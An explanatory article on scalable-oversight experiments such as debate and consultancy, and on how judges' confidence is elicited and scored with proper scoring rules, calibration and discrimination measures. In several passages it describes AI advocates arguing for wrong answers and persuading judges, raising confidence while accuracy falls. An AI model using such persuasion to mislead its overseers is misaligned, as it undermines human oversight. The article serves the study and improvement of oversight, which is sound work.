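# Scoring rules and payments for judges' confidence in AI oversight experiments

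## What is a judge's confidence, and why do oversight experiments ask for it?

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system whose work the supervisor cannot fully check. Developers train language models partly on human ratings of their answers, and a rater who cannot tell a true answer from a false one will reward whatever sounds true. Researchers have therefore proposed ways for AI systems to help a weaker party assess a stronger one. In experiments on these methods, the weaker party is the *judge*, a person or a less capable model that considers the AI systems' arguments and gives a verdict. In many experiments the judge also reports a probability that the verdict is right, called the judge's *confidence*. How much researchers can rely on it depends on how they ask for it, what they pay for it, and whether anyone ever learns the right answer.

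### Debate, consultancy and the hidden answer

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides between them. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a debater that makes a false claim makes it easier for its opponent to win, and training debaters to win should encourage them to argue honestly. The judge needs to be able to follow the debate but does not need to know the subject.

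The usual comparison is *consultancy*, in which one consultant argues for an assigned answer while the judge asks questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, introduced it as a worst case of training on human ratings. They gave the consultant the correct answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise, so the judge could infer nothing from which answer the consultant favoured. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, concede that this probably makes consultancy an easy baseline to beat. They also had judges answer without help.

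To test either set-up, experimenters need questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. They need the answer to check the judge's decision, and a judge who already knew it wouldn't need the arguments. Michael and colleagues used reading-comprehension questions about science fiction stories. The debaters had the whole story, while the judge saw only the question, two candidate answers, the arguments, and any short quotations the debaters chose to reveal. General knowledge was little use because the stories were invented. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) instead recruited lay people to judge claims about unfamiliar subjects such as mirror life and exascale computing, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. They acknowledge that every current experiment relies on an imperfect stand-in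 of this sort for the real case, in which a person supervises a system more capable than they are.

### Verdict, belief, confidence, satisfaction

Suppose Nora judges a debate about whether the captain in a story wrecked his ship on purpose. One debater quotes a line about insurance money, and the other quotes a line about a broken instrument. Nora's *verdict* is "on purpose", but according to the answer key the wreck was an accident. Her private *belief* is that there is about a 70% chance he did it on purpose. She enters 90% on the form as her *confidence*, because she has gone back and forth for twenty minutes and does not want to look indecisive. On a feedback sheet, she rates her *satisfaction* with the process five out of five, because both debaters answered everything she asked.

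Nora's verdict was wrong, but her belief may still have been reasonable, because a person who holds many beliefs at 70% should turn out wrong on three in ten of them. Her confidence overstated her belief by twenty points, and only she can know this, since the experimenters see only the form. Her satisfaction rating was about the debaters' conduct, and she would have given the same five if the correct answer had been "on purpose". Proper scoring rules reward reported probabilities so that an honest report has the best expected score. They are meant to close the gap between her belief and her confidence, and have no bearing on her satisfaction.

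A judge can also be satisfied with a debater's performance without being confident in the debater's answer. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Samuel Bowman described a judge who thinks that debater A was clearer and more cooperative and answered every point, but who enters 50-50 because A never made a complete case. Michael and colleagues collected probabilities for the answers separately from ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, of how well debaters engaged with their opponents and how good their evidence was. An experimenter who asks only "how confident do you feel after this debate?" will probably get a mixture of confidence and satisfaction.

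The meaning of a confidence rating also depends on the scale. Judges in that experiment divided 100% between two answers, so the favoured answer always had at least half. Carro and colleagues asked for the verdict first and then for a rating from 0, "not at all confident", to 100, "extremely confident". A judge could reasonably give a rating of 40 on that scale, but read as a probability, it would mean that she had chosen the answer she thought less likely. Analysts who treat such ratings as probabilities are therefore adding an assumption.

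### Reasons for collecting probabilities

A judge who is 51% confident in an answer gives the same verdict as one who is 99% confident, so a count of correct verdicts cannot distinguish a debate that settled the question from one that left the judge guessing. Probabilities also show changes in a judge's confidence that don't cross 50%. Michael and colleagues asked judges for probabilities before the first argument and again at every turn. The opening probabilities were between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates, which is good evidence that the judges did not know the answers at the start. The change from opening to closing probabilities gave an estimate of how much the judges had learned from each round.

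Confidence can also help decide which verdicts to accept. Oversight does not have to settle every case, and Bowman accepts that many debates will end unresolved, as long as the judge is right about those that do resolve. When Carro and colleagues discarded human verdicts with confidence below 75, accuracy among the rest rose from 61.3% to 74.0%. Raising the threshold to 85 left little more than a quarter of all the verdicts and increased accuracy only to 75.0%.

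Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, sorted cases by the confidence of an AI rater instead of a human judge. Their model rated the factual accuracy of each sentence many times, and its confidence was the share of its ratings that matched the most common one. Where that share was 62% or less, the researchers used the majority verdict of human raters. They did this for 280 of 1,918 sentences, and the human verdict was right on 71.3% of them, compared with 60.5% for the model's. Overall accuracy rose modestly, from 87.7% for the model alone to 89.3%. The gain depended on the model having low confidence where it tended to err, and on people erring less often than the model on those sentences.

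A third use is training. In the scheme that Bowman outlined, a judge who is 75% confident in answer A earns debater A a small reward and debater B a small penalty, whereas a bare verdict would have treated the debate as a clean win for A. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, objected that a standard training method uses only which of two speeches did better and discards information about how much better. They modified the method to use the judge's probabilities, and the resulting debaters beat debaters trained on bare preferences. That is evidence about persuading one particular judge model. The quality of the reward still depends on the quality of the probabilities, and Arnesen and colleagues had to retrain their judge model before using it because its stated probabilities were overconfident. The same dependence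 arises when developers train the system that answers the question. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, study using a weaker judge's assessment as a reward label for a stronger model's proposed answer.

Finally, a debate may leave the judge no better informed, because both sides' arguments are too long or too tangled for a non-expert to check. If the judge must still pick a side, a guess is recorded as a decision. Michael and colleagues asked for probabilities partly so that debate could "fail gracefully" in such cases, with the judge reporting something near 50%. This works only if judges report that uncertainty when they should, and the judges in their study were overconfident when they gave high probabilities.

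### Calibration and discrimination

All of these uses require a judge's confidence to be related to whether the judge is right. This relation has two parts, calibration and discrimination. *Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts at that confidence that are correct. For example, four in five of the verdicts that a judge gives at 80% confidence should be correct. *Discrimination* is how well confidence separates correct verdicts from wrong ones. A judge can have either without the other. The three judges in the invented table below reach the same ten verdicts, seven of them correct, and differ only in the confidence they report.

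| Question | Verdict | Omar | Pia | Ravi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| 2 | correct | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | correct | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| 4 | correct | 70% | 95% | 80% |
| 5 | wrong | 70% | 85% | 80% |
| 6 | correct | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| 7 | correct | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| 8 | correct | 70% | 95% | 60% |
| 9 | wrong | 70% | 85% | 60% |
| 10 | wrong | 70% | 85% | 60% |

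Omar is perfectly calibrated, since he says 70% and is right seven times in ten. But he has no discrimination, so his confidence can't be used to choose which verdicts to recheck. Pia is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 92%, but someone who knew her habits could drop every verdict below 90% and keep seven correct ones. Ravi is calibrated at both of his levels (four of five correct at 80%, three of five at 60%) and discriminates a little.

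Pia's fault is easier to fix. With enough of her past verdicts and the correct answers, an analyst can convert her 85% into a much lower figure. But no adjustment to Omar's 70% will separate his correct verdicts from his wrong ones.

A common summary of calibration is the *expected calibration error*. The analyst groups verdicts into bins of similar confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of verdicts in each bin. Pia's error is 29 percentage points. Omar's and Ravi's are both zero, so the measure doesn't capture the one respect in which Ravi is the more useful judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) plots the same kind of bins on a graph of accuracy against confidence, where a perfectly calibrated judge follows the diagonal. Real studies need far more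 than ten verdicts to measure calibration this way, because in a bin of five, a single verdict being right instead of wrong changes accuracy by 20 percentage points.

### Questions with a key, with a late answer, and with none

Calibration and discrimination both compare confidence with the correct answer, so neither can be measured until someone knows that answer. A *resolvable question* is one whose correct answer the experimenters know or will learn.

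Most debate experiments use questions with an answer key. Kenton and colleagues scored judges against the labels of nine existing datasets. But a key can be wrong. When Michael and colleagues asked debaters afterwards whether the marked answer was correct, the debaters called it ambiguous 10% of the time and leaned toward incorrect another 3%. The researchers estimated that a judge could expect at most about 92.5% accuracy. Strictly speaking, their judges were estimating which answer the question writer had marked, and the instructions told them so.

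Other questions resolve late, or only for some items. One of Bowman's examples of work for future systems is proposing molecules that might treat a new disease. A judge could hear two systems argue over a candidate molecule today, and laboratory results might settle the question years later, but only if someone chose to test that molecule. Researchers can store the judge's confidence and score it when results arrive. The tested molecules are unlikely to be a representative sample of those judged, since a favourable verdict is one reason to test a molecule.

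Some questions never resolve. Some of these are about values, such as whether a duty outweighs a promise. Others concern strategy or judgment, where nobody will observe what the rejected option would have led to. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral dilemmas and contested opinions, for which the debaters have no more access to a correct answer than the judge has. They say that accuracy was impossible to compute, so they measured persuasiveness by how often the judge sided with a given debater and by a chess-style rating built from those wins. Carro and colleagues left such questions out of their 2026 experiment because a shift in judges' beliefs about them would not necessarily mean better judgment.

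Leaving them out is a sound choice for one experiment, but oversight methods are meant for work that nobody can readily check. Bowman expects to train judges where answers are checkable and then use them in harder and stranger domains, and he calls the success of that transfer "a big open question". Confidence is an obvious measure to use in those domains because a judge can report it for any question. It is also a number on a familiar scale, so researchers can compare it before and after a debate or between set-ups. On questions with a key, more confident verdicts tend to be right more often, so it can seem reasonable to treat a rise in confidence as an improvement in judgment.

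The consultancy condition that Carro and colleagues ran in 2026 shows that a rise in judges' confidence can be a misleading measure of how well an oversight method works. Judges' average confidence rose from 57 to 73 while their accuracy fell from 51% to 49%. The researchers could detect the problem because they had the correct answers. On a question of value, they would have had only the confidence figures, and consultancy would have looked like the best method they tried because it raised confidence more than any other set-up with a single judge.

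## How does a proper scoring rule make honest reporting the best choice?

A *scoring rule* is a formula for grading a reported probability against the correct answer. For example, if a judge reports an 80% chance that an answer is correct, the rule gives her a score that depends on whether it is, and that score might decide her pay or her place on a leaderboard. She doesn't know which answer is correct when she reports, so she can only consider her expected score, which is the average of her scores under the two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than her actual belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one.

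The weights in that average are the judge's own probabilities, so even a judge whose belief is badly mistaken expects to score best by reporting it. Jolliffe and Stephenson note in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* that people sometimes call such a probability the true probability of the event, which is misleading because two forecasters can hold different beliefs about the same event.

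The idea came from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), who worked at the US Weather Bureau, complained in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* that existing grading systems tempted forecasters into "playing the system", because it is often easier to work out how a forecast will affect the grade than to predict the weather. Brier wanted a grade that gave forecasters no reason to do this. A debate judge could likewise spend her effort working out which number pays best instead of weighing the arguments.

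### The Brier score

Nora, the judge from the shipwreck debate, believed there was a 70% chance that the captain wrecked his ship on purpose, but entered 90% on the form. Write p for her belief and r for her report. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the report and the outcome, which counts as 1 if "on purpose" is correct and 0 if it isn't. She gets (1 − r)² in the first case and r² in the second. Zero is a perfect score and 1 is the worst. (Brier's own formula added up the squared gaps for both answers, so his scores are twice as large and run from 0 to 2.)

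Her expected score is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p(1 − p) + (r − p)²

Multiplying out the left side gives p − 2pr + r², and adding and subtracting p² then gives the right side. Her report r appears only in the last term, (r − p)², which is zero when r = p and positive otherwise. Reporting p is therefore better than any other report, so the Brier score is strictly proper. A misreport raises her expected penalty by the squared distance between her report and her belief.

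Nora's belief is 70%, so her expected score is 0.21 if she reports 70%. The 90% she entered gives an expected score of 0.25, and 100% would give 0.30. Reporting 50% would give 0.25, the same as 90%, so under this rule exaggerating by twenty points worsens her expected score as much as understating by twenty.

An experimenter can convert the score into money without changing the best report. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, treat two rules as equivalent when one is a positive multiple of the other plus an amount that doesn't depend on the report. Suppose Nora is 70% confident and earns $5 minus $5 times her Brier score. She expects $3.95 for reporting 70%, $3.75 for 90% and $3.50 for 100%. Reporting 75% costs her only a little over one cent on average, so she has very little financial reason to work out whether her belief is nearer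 70% or 75%.

### The log score

The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to the correct answer. In base 2, a judge who gave it 100% scores 0, one who gave it 50% scores −1, and one who gave it 25% scores −2. A higher log score is better, whereas a lower Brier score is better. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the literature uses both conventions.

Nora's expected log score is p log₂ r + (1 − p) log₂(1 − r). As she raises r, this changes at a rate proportional to

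(p − r) / (r(1 − r))

which is positive while r is below p and negative once r is above it. The expected score therefore rises until the report reaches her belief and falls afterwards, so the log score is also strictly proper. At 70% she expects about −0.88, and at 90% about −1.10.

The difference between the two, 0.22, is the expected cost of the misreport. In general, this cost is

p log₂(p / r) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − r))

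Statisticians call this quantity the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the report from the belief. To compute it, we divide the probability Nora believes for each answer by the probability she reports, take the logarithm, and average the results using her beliefs as weights. The divergence is zero when report and belief agree and positive otherwise. If we use the negative of the log score to measure how surprising the correct answer was, the divergence is how much more surprised Nora should expect somebody who trusts her form to be than somebody who shares her belief.

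The log score penalizes exaggeration more than understatement. If Nora reported 50%, her expected score would be −1.00, a loss of 0.12, which is slightly more than half the loss from reporting 90%.

### Why paying for the probability itself fails

If a judge were paid in proportion to the probability she placed on the correct answer, she would earn $7 for 70%, $9 for 90%, and so on. Nora's expected payment, as a fraction of the full $10, would be pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). With p at 70%, this is 0.3 + 0.4r, which is highest when r is 100%, so she would do best to overstate her confidence. The table gives her expected score under each rule.

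| Nora's report | Brier score (lower is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Linear payment (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −1.00 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | −0.88 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.25 | −1.10 | 0.66 |
| 95% | 0.27 | −1.35 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

Under the linear payment, a judge with a belief of 51% should report 100% too, because the expected payment rises with the report for any belief above 50%. Jolliffe and Stephenson show that the best report is always 0% or 100%, except for a judge at exactly 50%, whose expected payment is the same whatever she reports. If judges paid this way all report 100%, the experimenter learns which answer each judge thinks is more likely, but not how confident she is.

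Paying judges a bonus for each correct verdict has a different fault. It gives them a reason to choose the answer they think likelier, but no financial reason to be careful about their confidence. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) classifies this *zero-one* rule as proper but not strictly proper. Nora can't gain by misreporting, but every report above 50% gives her the same 70% chance of the bonus, so she has no financial reason to prefer 70% to 99%.

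### Choosing between the two rules

The Brier and log scores differ most in practice in how they treat confident errors. The wreck was an accident according to the answer key, so Nora's 90% scored 0.81 under the Brier rule and would score −3.32 under the log rule. Had she entered 99%, the scores would have been 0.98 and −6.64. At 100%, the Brier score reaches its maximum of 1, while the log score is minus infinity, and so is her average, however well she does on the other questions.

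An experimenter who uses the log score therefore has to limit the penalty for confident errors. One way is to accept only reports between 1% and 99%. A judge with a belief of 99.5% then does best to report 99%, and judges whose beliefs fall within that range still do best to report them. Setting a minimum score is worse, because if no error is penalized more than an error at 99%, a judge who is 99.5% sure can report 100% without risking a larger penalty.

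The choice of rule can also change which of two judges scores better. Suppose two judges are each right 95% of the time, but one always reports 99.9% confidence and the other always reports 85%. The first has the better Brier score (about 0.050 against 0.058), while the second has the better log score (about −0.36 against −0.50). Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data, and they advise choosing a rule that suits the application.

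A result by Schervish, which Gneiting and Raftery restate, helps with that choice. Developers might accept an AI system's answer only if the judge's probability for it is above some threshold, which they would set high if accepting a wrong answer was much worse than rejecting a right one. Schervish showed that a proper score for a two-answer question adds up the losses from these decisions over all possible thresholds, and that each rule weights the thresholds differently. The Brier score weights them all equally. The log score weights a threshold of q by 1/(q(1 − q)), so a threshold of 99% counts about 25 times as much as one of 50%. The log score is a natural choice if people will act only on near-certainty. Carro and colleagues discarded verdicts below 75% or 85%. In an experiment like that, the distinction between 99% and 99.9% hardly matters, so the Brier score is probably the better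 fit.

### Every proper rule comes from a convex curve

There are infinitely many strictly proper rules, and they all share a geometric property. Higher scores are better in this explanation, so the Brier score gets a minus sign. On a graph with the judge's belief p along the bottom, the curve G shows the expected score of an honest report at each belief. The expected score of a single fixed report, such as 90%, is a straight line across all beliefs, because it is a weighted average of two fixed numbers, the score if the answer is right and the score if it is wrong.

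The line meets the curve at p = 90%, where a report of 90% is honest. If the rule is proper, the line can't go above the curve anywhere else, because a judge whose belief was at that point would do better by reporting 90% than by being honest. The same holds for every other report, so every point on the curve has a line that touches it there and never goes above the curve. This makes the curve *convex*, meaning that it never bends downward.

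The argument also works in reverse. Take any strictly convex curve G with slope G′, and pay a judge who reports r

- G(r) + (1 − r)G′(r) if the answer is right
- G(r) − rG′(r) if it is wrong

Suppose a judge believes the probability is p but reports r. A scoring rule is strictly proper if the judge's expected score is the height at p of the line that touches a strictly convex curve at r. The vertical gap between the curve and the line at p is the expected score the judge loses by misreporting. The curve p² − p gives the Brier score with its minus sign, and the gap is (r − p)². The curve p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) gives the log score, and the gap is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. McCarthy stated a general version of this result in 1956, and Savage developed it in 1971. Gneiting and Raftery gave a rigorous version and extended it to forecasts of almost any kind of quantity.

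The linear payment fails this test. At a belief of 70%, the expected payment is 0.58 for an honest report but 0.70 for a report of 100%, so the line for the 100% report lies above the curve.

Convexity also gives the judge a reason to become better informed. Suppose Nora thinks another round of debate is equally likely to leave her at 90% or 50%. Her expected Brier score would then be 0.09 or 0.25, an average of 0.17, compared with 0.21 if she stops now. Without a penalty for extra rounds, another round would always look worthwhile, so Michael and colleagues, who scored their judges with the log rule, deducted a small amount for each one.

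### Splitting the Brier score into its parts

A strictly proper score combines several things an experimenter would like to know separately. In 1973 Murphy showed how to divide the Brier score into a term for calibration, a term for discrimination and a term for the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves. Put all the verdicts that a judge gave at the same confidence into one group. Let r be the confidence in a group, a the share of its verdicts that are correct, and A the judge's accuracy over all the groups. The average Brier score is then

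average of (r − a)² − average of (a − A)² + A(1 − A)

where the averages run over the groups, weighted by the number of verdicts in each. The first term is the penalty for poor calibration. The second is the credit for discrimination, and it is large when accuracy differs a lot between one level of confidence and another. The third depends only on overall accuracy.

The proof uses the same identity as Nora's case. If a share a of the verdicts in a group is correct, the group's average score is a(1 − a) + (r − a)². Averaging a(1 − a) over the groups gives A(1 − A) minus the average of (a − A)². *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) gives the same steps in full.

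The three judges from the earlier table, Omar, Pia and Ravi, each got seven of ten verdicts right, so they have the same uncertainty term.

| Judge | Calibration penalty | Discrimination credit | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar (always 70%) | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Pia (95% when right, 85% when wrong) | 0.219 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.219 |
| Ravi (80% or 60%) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

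Pia discriminates perfectly but has the worst Brier score of the three. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) proposes that a useful forecast should score better than its uncertainty term, and Pia narrowly fails that test. An experimenter who saw only the total Brier scores would drop her and keep Omar.

Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, interprets the calibration penalty more practically, as the amount a judge's score would improve if each report were replaced with the accuracy the judge achieved at that level of confidence. In Pia's case, 95% becomes 100% and 85% becomes 0%, and her Brier score falls from 0.219 to zero. Siegert warns of overfitting when there are nearly as many levels of confidence as forecasts. He also notes that the decomposition's terms no longer add up exactly if an analyst puts different reports, such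 as 81% and 84%, into one bin and uses the bin's average.

The discrimination credit is also limited because it measures how much accuracy varies between groups but not the direction of the variation. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong. If the two outcomes are equally common, this forecaster gets the highest possible discrimination credit, 0.25, and only the calibration penalty of 1 shows that the forecasts are wrong.

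### Two calibrated judges with very different scores

Suppose one judge reports 50% on every question. Another reports 90% for her chosen answer and is right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The first judge's Brier score is 0.25 whatever the answers are. The second judge's score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09.

The second judge is plainly more useful, but how the decomposition explains her score depends on what the analyst counts as the outcome. If the outcome is whether her verdict was correct, she has only one level of confidence and earns no discrimination credit, so her low score of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 comes entirely from her accuracy. If the outcome is whether answer A was correct, and A and B are correct equally often, she reports 90% for A on half the questions and 10% on the other half. The uncertainty term is then 0.25 and her discrimination credit is 0.16, which gives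 the same total of 0.09. This credit shows that she can tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't indicate which of her verdicts to recheck. An oversight method that improves judges' Brier scores may therefore have made them more accurate without making their confidence a better guide to their errors.

The score also depends on how hard the questions are. Gneiting and Raftery caution that average scores are directly comparable only when they cover exactly the same set of situations. If judges hear debates on one set of questions and consultancies on another, a difference in their Brier scores may be due to the questions rather than the format.

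One remedy is to report each judge's improvement over a baseline, such as the score from always reporting the share of questions on which A was correct. Meteorologists call this a *skill score*. Gneiting and Raftery warn that such scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, though Murphy found that for the Brier score the benefit from misreporting becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows. The baseline also depends on which constant report is used. When the two answers are correct equally often, always reporting 50% for A has an expected Brier score of 0.25, always reporting 70% has 0.29, and always reporting 100% has 0.50, though none of these requires any knowledge of the questions. Jolliffe and Stephenson prove that a proper rule that averages the scores of individual forecasts can't give every constant report the same expected score. The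 usual benchmark of 0.25 is therefore the best expected score for an ignorant judge on such questions, and many ignorant judges would do worse.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers who study AI systems often report the expected calibration error in place of the calibration penalty, or beside it. For N verdicts, with n of them in a given bin, the formula is

sum over bins of (n / N) × |accuracy − average confidence|

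This measure differs from the calibration penalty mainly in not squaring the gaps, so its result is in percentage points and easier to read. Pia's 29 points are the average of a 5-point gap on seven verdicts and an 85-point gap on three.

The measured error depends on the bins. With a single bin from 50% to 100%, Pia's average confidence is 92% and her accuracy is 70%, so her error falls to 22 points without any change in her reports. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose a judge is right 80% of the time when she says 60% and 70% of the time when she says 90%, and she uses each level equally often. Her average confidence and her accuracy are both 75%, so one wide bin gives an error of zero, while separate bins give an error of 20 points. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports that the common choice of 15 equal bins understated the error for some of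 its models and datasets.

How much this matters varies between studies. In *Rescaling confidence* (2026), the estimated error of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differed by up to about 13% in relative terms between 10 bins and 20. The model reported mostly 90, 95 or 100, so moving a bin's edge slightly could shift a large share of its answers into another bin. Human judges who favour round numbers would cause the same problem. By contrast, *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that estimates for two models' answers in languages other than English were stable with 10 or more bins. The estimates for Meta's LLaMA-3 stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%.

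Small samples push up the estimate of calibration error. A perfectly calibrated judge who gives ten verdicts at 70% usually won't be right exactly seven times, and because the formula ignores the sign of each gap, good luck and bad luck both count as error. Her estimated error will average about 11 points, although her true error is zero. With a hundred verdicts, it will still average nearly 4 points. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows the effect in real data. The average estimate over 100 random samples fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, and the standard deviation across samples fell from 0.038 to 0.008. A debate experiment with fifty verdicts in each condition could easily show a difference of a few points between conditions when there is none.

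Using more bins makes this worse, because each bin holds fewer verdicts. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that each sample size has a number of bins that gives the least biased estimate, and that this number grows with the sample size. According to *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024), the best number grows only as the cube root of the sample size, and the estimation error shrinks at the same rate. Eight times as many verdicts would justify twice as many bins and roughly halve the error. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses the data to choose the number, adding bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next.

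Expected calibration error is also not a proper scoring rule, so it would be a poor basis for pay. A judge who knows that she is right 70% of the time overall can report 70% on every question, as Omar does, and expect an error close to zero over many questions, even though her reports hide whatever she knows about individual questions. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) similarly notes that a model that gives uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low error when accuracy is high.

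The Brier score can also mislead when accuracy is very poor. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, LLaMA-3's answers in Chinese had the worst calibration error of any language, 42%, but one of the best Brier scores outside English, about 0.20. This can happen when a model is nearly always wrong but only moderately confident. For example, an answerer who is never right and always reports 42% confidence has a Brier score of 0.18. *Beyond the Final Layer* advises against interpreting calibration measures at all when accuracy is at or below chance. The LLaMA-3 result is a good reason to publish accuracy beside any confidence score.

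### An honest report of a bad belief

The proofs above show what a judge should report given her belief, but they don't cover how she formed it. If a consultant has persuaded her that a false answer is 90% likely, a proper scoring rule gives her a reason to report 90%, which is honest but inaccurate. The rule also rewards her for learning more, but in a debate or consultancy she learns mainly what the advocates choose to show her. If they have selected the evidence skilfully, she may expect another round to improve her score when it will actually make her score worse.

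Brier's paper includes a series of 85 forecasts in which rain fell on only half of the occasions when the forecast probability was 80% or more. Brier suggested that the forecaster adjust his scale. We can't tell from the figures whether the forecaster believed those high probabilities or exaggerated them, because both would produce the same table. A proper scoring rule is meant to prevent deliberate exaggeration, provided that the judge understands the rule, wants the best average score, and expects somebody to learn the answer. If those conditions hold, any remaining overconfidence is in the judge's beliefs. Michael and colleagues used a strictly proper rule, and their judges were still overconfident at high probabilities.

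## How have debate experiments asked human judges for probabilities, and what did they find?

In the 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges divided 100% between the two answers before the first argument and again after every round. After each round, the judge also wrote comments or questions for the debaters, and then either ended the debate or asked for another round. The researchers scored only the final probabilities. If p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times she chose to continue, her score was

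log₂ p − 0.05t

While a judge was deciding, a bar graph showed the score she would get if each answer was correct. If she had continued twice and was 90% confident in one answer, the bars would show −0.25 if she was right and −3.42 if she was wrong. The researchers asked judges to maximize their average score and ranked them by it on a leaderboard, but paid them by the hour regardless of their scores.

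One of the published debates is about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in one of the stories, sold small arms to some Cubans. The judge began at 50% for the answer that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats. She went down to 30% after the opening statements because she thought the debater for that answer had offered no evidence about the arms. A round later she admitted she had misread that debater's statement and went up to 60%. After the third round she entered 99% and ended the debate. The answer was correct, and she scored about −0.11, nearly all of it from the per-turn penalty. On the same question, a judge who heard only a human consultant arguing for the wrong answer did not reach the correct one.

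The 19 participants took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student. They learned the correct answer after every debate and met regularly to discuss the debates that had gone wrong. The researchers wanted judges to be as effective as possible, so the results probably show what practised, well-informed judges can do. Lay people would probably do worse.

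### Scores with and without the turn cost

Judges were right in 84% of debates between people and in 74% of consultancies with a human consultant. The researchers also ran both formats with GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in place of the human advocates. In the table, the score without the turn cost adds back 0.05 for every round. These scores are approximate and should be 0.05 lower if the opening round was free. The next column gives the score of an imaginary judge who reaches the same verdicts but always reports her overall accuracy as her confidence.

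| Setting | Sessions | Accuracy | Average rounds | Average score | Without turn cost | Always reporting the accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | −0.89 | −0.76 | −0.63 | 0.11 |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | −1.24 | −1.04 | −0.83 | 0.17 |
| AI debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | −1.20 | −1.01 | −0.76 | 0.16 |
| AI consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | −1.16 | −0.95 | −0.72 | 0.17 |

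A judge who reported 50% at the start and stopped would score −1. Michael and colleagues observe that, given the turn cost, the average judge would have scored better that way than by going through a human consultancy or either of the AI formats. The turn cost only partly explains this. Without it, the scores in those three settings are still between −0.95 and −1.04, about the same as for reporting 50%, even though the judges were right at least 74% of the time.

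The rest of the explanation is in the probabilities they reported. If the judges in human consultancies had given the same verdicts but reported 74% every time, they would have averaged

0.74 × log₂ 0.74 + 0.26 × log₂ 0.26 ≈ −0.83

The imaginary judge has no discrimination, but she outscores the real judges by about 0.2. She has the advantage of knowing her own accuracy, which the real judges could only estimate from the feedback. Even so, these judges lowered their log scores, on balance, by varying their confidence from one question to the next. Judges in human debates also scored below the imaginary judge, by about 0.12.

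A few very confident errors can cause this. A report of 99% scores 0.42 higher than a report of 74% if the verdict is right, and 4.70 lower if it is wrong. One error therefore cancels the gain from eleven correct verdicts at that confidence.

The judges in human debates made such errors. Among final verdicts with at least 95% confidence, 88% were correct, only four percentage points above the accuracy of all verdicts. Under this rule, most of the loss from overconfidence comes from the last few points of the scale. If a judge is right 88% of the time on some group of questions, reporting 95% instead of 88% lowers her average score by about 0.05 per question, and reporting 99% lowers it by about 0.28.

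Debate also had the lowest calibration error, at 0.11 against 0.17 for human consultancy. Both figures include some noise, since even perfectly calibrated judges would show an average error of about 7 percentage points with 96 verdicts spread evenly over five bins, and nearly 6 with 154. The 6-point difference between the two formats is therefore suggestive at best. The judges had also practised debate for longer, because the researchers began collecting human debates in February 2023 and added consultancy only in June. The researchers say that by the time regular feedback sessions started, participants were experienced with human debates but still learning how to handle consultants. The difference in accuracy remained statistically significant after controlling for which judge was deciding, but only barely (p = 0.0487).

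### When another turn is worth its cost

Each round carries a 0.05 penalty, so the judge has to decide when to stop. If she stops now and reports honestly, her expected log score depends only on her current belief. It is −0.47 if she is 90% confident in an answer and −1 if she is at 50%. Another round is worthwhile if she expects it to raise this score by more than 0.05 on average.

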